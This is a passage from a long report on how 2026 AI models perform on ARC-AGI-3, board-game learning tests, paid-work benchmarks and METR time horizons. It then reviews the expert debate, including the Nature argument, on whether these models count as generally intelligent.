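| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

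With the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped a great deal, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, more reasoning made little difference. It also tended to make runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

The benchmark's design magnifies improvements like this one. Suppose a game has six levels, and a model matches the human baseline on every level it works out. If the model has a 50% chance of working out each level, its expected score is only 9%, because it usually gets stuck early and the later levels are worth more. With a 90% chance the expected score is 64%, and with a 99% chance it is 96%. Real games are more complicated, but a rise from about 8% to 63% could mean that a model went from solving half the levels it reached to solving 90% of them. That would still be a large improvement,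 because the model would fail a fifth as often.

Other companies soon caught up. The table gives the best scores with each harness. The newer scores with the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results for the year.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
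| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they are weak evidence of which model is better.

### Separating the model from the harness

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison.

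With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raises the score from 7.8 to 62.7, a gain of 54.9 points. Giving Astra the adapter at maximum effort adds another 35.9 points, bringing the score to 98.6. By this calculation, the newer model accounts for 60% of the total rise of 90.8 points.

The split would be different if we changed the harness first. To calculate that split, we need Sol's score on the semi-private games with its reasoning preserved, which we can estimate from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In July, OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with the official harness and then with two settings from its own products, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the semi-private games, the same settings might also add 25 points, or they might multiply the score by 2.9.

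| Order of changes | Points from the newer model | Points from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 54.9 | 35.9 |
| Harness first, if it adds 25 points to Sol's score | 65.8 | 25.0 |
| Harness first, if it multiplies Sol's score by 2.9 | 76.1 | 14.7 |

On all three assumptions, the newer model accounts for most of the rise.

OpenAI's two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With the two settings on, Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

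Preserved reasoning can't fully explain Astra's gain, however. With effort set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

The comparison of Sol with Astra also assumes that the standard harness stayed the same between their tests. The July and September descriptions largely agree that the model keeps its visible notes and loses its private reasoning. However, ARC Prize wrote in September that a model could carry its notes through the whole game, whereas the July harness dropped old messages. If this reflects a change in the harness, Astra had an easier test than Sol. ARC Prize's update log lists changes to the scoring and to individual games but none to the harness, so the 54.9-point gap is probably a fair comparison.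 The scoring changes can't explain the gap either, since they raised scores by only about half a point and came before both tests.

### Which harness gives the fairer score

ARC Prize originally intended to publish official results only for the standard harness because it was concerned that people who know the games can build their own understanding into the software. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the Duke researchers had worked with, so the harness helped with at least one game that was new to them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper nevertheless treats the results as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

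Scores on the public games are even easier to raise. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on these games from about 30% to 100%. Because the games are public, this is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar games than Astra's result is.

The provider adapter manages memory and contains no advice about how to play. Any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

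The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. Few of them would have done well if they had forgotten it each time.

### How Astra played

Astra's notes were short and precise. In one game, where it had to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, it recorded in a single line the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Nobody had given it this notation. Earlier models had also written notes in shorthand, but ARC Prize found that Astra's were more exact and packed in more information.

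With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that models able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people.

This efficiency is only in the number of actions taken. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The scoring rules also don't count thinking, so a model can consider far more possibilities before each move than a person would have the patience for.

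ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go, and it checked the predictions against what it saw. The human players had no such tools, so this run can't be fairly compared with theirs. But Astra did build an explicit account of an unfamiliar game and test it, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had largely failed to do a few months earlier.

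### Whether practice could explain the rise

The foundation warns in its paper that a developer could train a model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The public materials are 25 games, software that runs them at more than 2,000 frames a second, and 342 recordings of people playing. OpenAI had studied the benchmark closely by July, so it had the means and a motive to train Astra this way, but neither is evidence that it did.

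Practice on one ARC-AGI format doesn't seem to help much with another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. We would expect this if developers had trained these smaller models on grid puzzles and not on games. But the games also take hundreds of moves, and a small model may lose track.

A model much weaker than the leading ones may also score well if it has software that suits the games. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, more than Astra scored with the standard harness, although they were tested on different private games. ARC Prize says that in the team's entry that won the halfway stage, an open model with 27 billion parameters wrote and ran code as it played. The final entry may have been different.

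Even a model that has practised extensively would have to discover the rules of each private game, because no training game contains them. Practice could teach it a general approach, such as pressing each key once, noting what moves and looking for a pattern to match. The 99.9% result therefore shows that Astra can learn new rules quickly in this kind of game. If practice explains the rise, that ability should weaken as the games become less like ARC-AGI-3.

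To find out, a different team could build games with another interface, elements of chance or no clear end, and test Astra on them before developers could prepare. OpenAI could also train a copy of the model without any games and compare the two. Comparing public and private scores would be less informative. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the standard harness, but ARC Prize deliberately made the private games harder, and a model that scores 99.9% on them can't score much higher on the public ones.

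### Learning from repeated play

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests learning by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a mostly card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the models receive the rulebook, so the difficulty is strategy. The tested portion takes an experienced player two to four hours, and the score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21.

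Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, even though Epoch AI had encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their games would count. An experienced human player had scored 20.

The models' main weakness was handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They also kept choosing similar decks even though they had plenty of free games to try others. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes were not the only problem. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that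 models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

That conclusion soon needed revising. According to Epoch AI, Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player in Epoch AI's tests had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets a player avoid most of the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

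A model might score highly without learning anything if it plays well from the first game. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two, both of which count toward its score. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October it was between two and three objectives for several leading models, and five for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the test. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

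This improvement is harder to attribute to coverage than a high score is. Training on other card games could make a model better at *Earthborne Rangers* from the start, but to improve between the second game and the tenth, it has to learn something specific to this game. The networks' weights don't change during the test, so everything a model learns must be stored in its notes or in summaries of earlier play. Developers could still have trained models to take useful notes, which would be practice at learning itself.

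The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed the human study, and Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two. Their first games didn't count towards their score, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. The models' scores also depended on memory settings. Reducing the amount of text a model could hold before it had to summarise raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9.

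Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known card game. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true of the adapter result. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be proof of AGI, and of Astra it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require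 new ideas.

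## Performance in paid work and other long tasks

Paid work often lacks the clear rules and goals of a game. A job can take days, the client may have only a rough idea of what they want, and a person decides whether the result is good enough. Clients commission work because they need it, so their jobs are better evidence of everyday usefulness than questions written for a test. But researchers who turn jobs into a benchmark have to choose ones with complete instructions and a result they can grade, which removes some of the vagueness.

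### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. People do most of these occupations at a computer. Experienced professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a person's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the person's in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

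The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's version at least as good.

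Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to the nine months between October 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5%, and July 2026. Part of the rise comes from a better harness, which the Center for AI Safety used for the three newest models in the table. It gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8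 in conditions that were similar apart from the budget, so the model itself probably accounts for much of the latest increase.

GPT-5.2 matched professionals 70.9% of the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the freelance projects. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and mostly call for documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects call for 3D models, video or sound. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence therefore applies to claims that a model does a certain percentage of professional work.

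Even Fable 5's better projects had faults. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs looked crude up close. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match the picture.

A grader has to open the 3D file to catch that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for this kind of inspection and adjusted its strictness until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a developer who used such a judge as the grader in RL would reward a lot of work that clients would reject.

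Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they argue that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what a client forgot to mention, which a task with a complete brief does not test.

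### Astra's results on computer and office work

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks of this general kind. The table compares it with its predecessor and with an Anthropic model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench, office procedures | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

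In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 吴 (2026) attributes the lower scores to the type of task. Astra approaches or exceeds human performance when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but it still often fails when the procedure is long and the goal is vague. Suppose an office asks an agent to handle a customer's refund. The agent has to find the right customer among several with similar names, work out which policy applies, change the records in two systems and tell the right colleague. Each step is easy, but the agent fails to complete the task if it misses one.

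The explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it because they are not on a common scale. The OSWorld score includes partial credit, so an agent that completed 70% of every task would score 70% without finishing any. A stricter grader would have given Astra a lower score for the same performance. The OSWorld score also covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

Astra improved most on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score. That test is also the closest to the professional settings that OpenAI targeted in training, so we would expect this improvement from training coverage. On OSWorld, Astra's advantage was partly speed. It took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

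### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon expresses ability in units that people can easily picture. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

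chance of success = σ(b × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function as in Epoch AI's index. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. Both horizons are measured in the time a person needs, and the model itself usually takes much less.

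METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points determine the whole curve, with b at about 0.57.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

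If we extend the curve to 99%, the horizon shrinks to about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) probably attributes another model's time horizons to Astra (12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months before Astra, was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. That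 is presumably the 50% figure, which METR normally uses for its headline. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

### How far to trust the horizons

The estimates for recent models are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of METR's tasks and few long ones remained to test it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other lengths were estimates. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update includes longer tasks.

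Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

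The horizon also rests on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to jump as its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

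Outside software, the assumption can fail completely. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A one-week horizon in software therefore does not mean that a model can do a week's work in every job.

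### Why small error rates matter in long jobs

In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string the steps together. Errors compound over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of a long answer that earns credit only when every token is right. Suppose a job has 20 steps, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.95^20 of the jobs, or 36%. At 99% a step, it finishes 82%.

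Checking its work also helps a model finish more jobs. If the model that is right 95% of the time corrects half of its mistakes, it finishes 60% of the jobs instead of 36%.

Independent mistakes explain only some of GPT-5's failures. If they were the only cause, its chance of success would halve with each additional 2 hours 17 minutes of task length, and its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes rather than 25. Some tasks are hard for it for reasons unrelated to length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore reflects a mix of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and running it again will fix only some of the failures.

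### Work inside the AI companies

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The times METR gives for how long humans take are also for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code would be faster and would know things nobody had written down.

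AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, where these difficulties are present. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, which is the running of finished models. It is surprising that they did worst at a kind of programming, the field in which developers have trained models most intensively. Even within one company's research, the field of work is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed.

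In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam projected 80% horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at around 12 minutes in September.

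The gap is evidence against using benchmark horizons to forecast performance in ordinary work, but its size is doubtful. Naam compares a projection with a measurement, so errors in the projection add to the gap. Requiring a high success rate also makes the result very sensitive to faulty requests, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests were impossible to carry out as written, a perfect model would just reach 80%, and a very good one would fall short however brief the task. The 46% figure for two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that agents often succeed at jobs far longer than 12 minutes, although they are not dependable at any length.

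Agents seem weakest at work that requires judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are a small sample of work that requires judgment, and METR chose them for their relevance to AI research. But METR's staff design tests as part of their daily work, so they were well placed to recognise a good one.

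Agents nevertheless do a large amount of work in these companies. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. This ratio measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a failed attempt counts as much as a day spent on a successful one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, the Remote Labor Index's experience with an AI judge is a reason for caution about the exact share, but generous grading alone would be unlikely to produce such a steep rise.

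### A shop run by an AI

Running a business combines many kinds of work over many months. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' requests for time off without accounting for the consequences.

The loss is weak evidence by itself, because new shops often lose money at first and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are more informative. Paying rent and checking a staff rota are easy tasks that current models could do correctly if asked. The AI manager had to notice without a prompt that they needed doing, and keep track of how one decision affected the next. Benchmarks rarely test this, because their tasks begin with a request.

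### Why slow adoption is weak evidence

People use AI in a wide range of jobs. About a quarter of US businesses use it, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

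Low use is poor evidence that the models lack ability, because the other three quarters of businesses may have other reasons for not using them. A bank that needs a year to approve any new software would adopt a perfect model as slowly as a poor one. Firms also have to settle who is liable for mistakes, give the software access to their records and reorganise jobs around it. The leading models of December 2026 are only weeks old, so today's habits mostly reflect experience with weaker ones. Wide use is equally poor evidence of high ability, since a business counts as a user even if it only has a model tidy up its emails.

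### What paid work can show about breadth

Results from real jobs are the best available check on whether a model is general-purpose in practice, because they show whether clients or colleagues would accept its work across fields that evaluators did not choose for their resemblance to exams. By that standard, the leading models are clearly no longer narrow, but the range of work they can do depends heavily on the quality required. Fable 5 could produce something for nearly any freelance project, but it matched the professional's work on fewer than one in six.

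These results are much less useful for determining how a model acquired its abilities. Developers sell their models to businesses, so they train them on business tasks. When Astra handles an office procedure well, it may be applying general skill or it may have practised hundreds of similar procedures, and a client can't tell which and has no reason to care. Failure is just as ambiguous, because an agent that ruins a floor plan may lack training in architecture, have misread the drawing, or not have known what the client wanted.

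The pattern of strengths and weaknesses fits the coverage explanation. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and METR found that the models were behind people in work that needs judgment. If skill at checkable tasks transferred freely, we would expect judgment to have improved too. But judgment may have improved from a lower starting point, and one round of METR's new tests can't show a trend.

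Projects that machines grade badly are a better place to look for transfer. Fable 5's animations and 3D models were noticeably better than those of earlier language models, even though an AI judge can't reliably tell good work from bad in these fields, which should make automatic RL difficult. Skills from programming may have carried over, since an agent can build a 3D model by writing code. Anthropic could also have had professionals make examples for Fable 5 to imitate. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to compare Fable 5's gains in each field with a list of the fields in which Anthropic had bought or made training data.

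## How experts judge the claim of generality

Experts who have seen the same scores disagree about whether the leading models are generally intelligent. They disagree partly about what the models can do, but more about what the models' behaviour proves and what "general" means.

### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes probably the strongest case that general intelligence has arrived. Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Nature published their article in February 2026, seven months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

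They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth, across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth. They then drop requirements that no person meets. A generally intelligent system need not be free of error, master every field or surpass people, and it need not work as a human brain does. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

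1. We judge that other people are generally intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
3. The leading models do at least as much as we would accept as proof in a person.
4. The leading models are therefore generally intelligent.

On this view, general intelligence is the best explanation of a large body of behaviour, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that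 models had reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The proofs of autumn 2026 now count towards the top tier, at least in mathematics.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an earlier version of this argument in their 2023 article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults. They consider a system narrow if it performs only the tasks its engineers had in mind, however many there are. Gato, with its 604 tasks, would be narrow by this standard. They consider a language model general because a user can describe a new task in the prompt. Their example is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

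Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still holds this view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If he is right, any capability jump in 2026 could only have made the models better, because they were already general.

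### Objections and answers

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the answers, and philosophers discuss them below the article.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models have no internal picture of the physical world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
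| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models do nothing until someone asks | An oracle that only answers questions can still be intelligent |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
| Models need far more data than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a year |

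The answer about chess is the weakest for this purpose. It is true of skill at chess, but the master who took a year, like the quicker of Sutskever's two students, would probably also do better at something new, and general intelligence is supposed to cover new tasks as well as familiar ones. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition will therefore think that giving this answer concedes the main point. Joscha Bach, a longstanding AGI researcher, makes a similar objection to Musser. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn better.

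The answer about oracles is better, but it leaves out initiative, which matters in practice. In the Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner suggests that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. An oracle in charge of the San Francisco shop could have been able to explain how to pay the rent and still have lost the lease because nobody asked it. Chen and colleagues can reply that the oracle lacks initiative, not intelligence, but an employer would still want to know that.

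Another contributor, Daniel Story, thinks Chen and colleagues treat bodies inconsistently. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then say that including tasks that involve movement is biased towards humans. They could fix this by stating which tasks count as cognitive. Their conclusion would then depend largely on the list, since leaving out vision or navigation favours language models.

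A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks which "it" is supposed to be intelligent, since users and marketing departments decide where one AI system ends and the next begins. As a general objection, this seems too strong, because we can identify a particular set of weights and a particular harness. But it is a fair warning about how people use the evidence. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, but the AGI Society points out that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check the proof.

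### Whether people and models are comparable

Three replies attack the idea that the same behaviour should lead to the same conclusion in a person and a machine.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, imagines a lookup table large enough to hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type. The table would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. Maudlin infers that intelligence can't simply be a matter of behaviour, and that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. When a person does something clever, we know that they have a brain like ours and aren't copying from a phone, but we have no such knowledge about a model.

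Such a table could not exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible 100-word messages and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says, correctly, that the point is conceptual. It defeats any definition of intelligence as behaviour alone, but not an inference from behaviour to its best explanation. A network of limited size can't have stored every answer, so it must have some more compact way of producing them. That could be a general ability to reason or a very large collection of narrower methods.

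Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that human minds, unlike language models, are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how minds produce behaviour, so we have no explanation of human behaviour that competes with intelligence. Engineers built language models to predict the next token, and in Vannacci's view this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. Establishing that they have general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

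No computer program seems able to meet this standard, since a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but the test would reject any instance of it. The letter also confuses two levels of explanation. "It predicts the next token" describes the form of a model's output, not how the network arrived at a correct step in a new proof. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the description accurate but misleading as a complete account. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

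The third reply is more empirical. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their shorter response in Nature. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They object that developers increasingly train on benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They also cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

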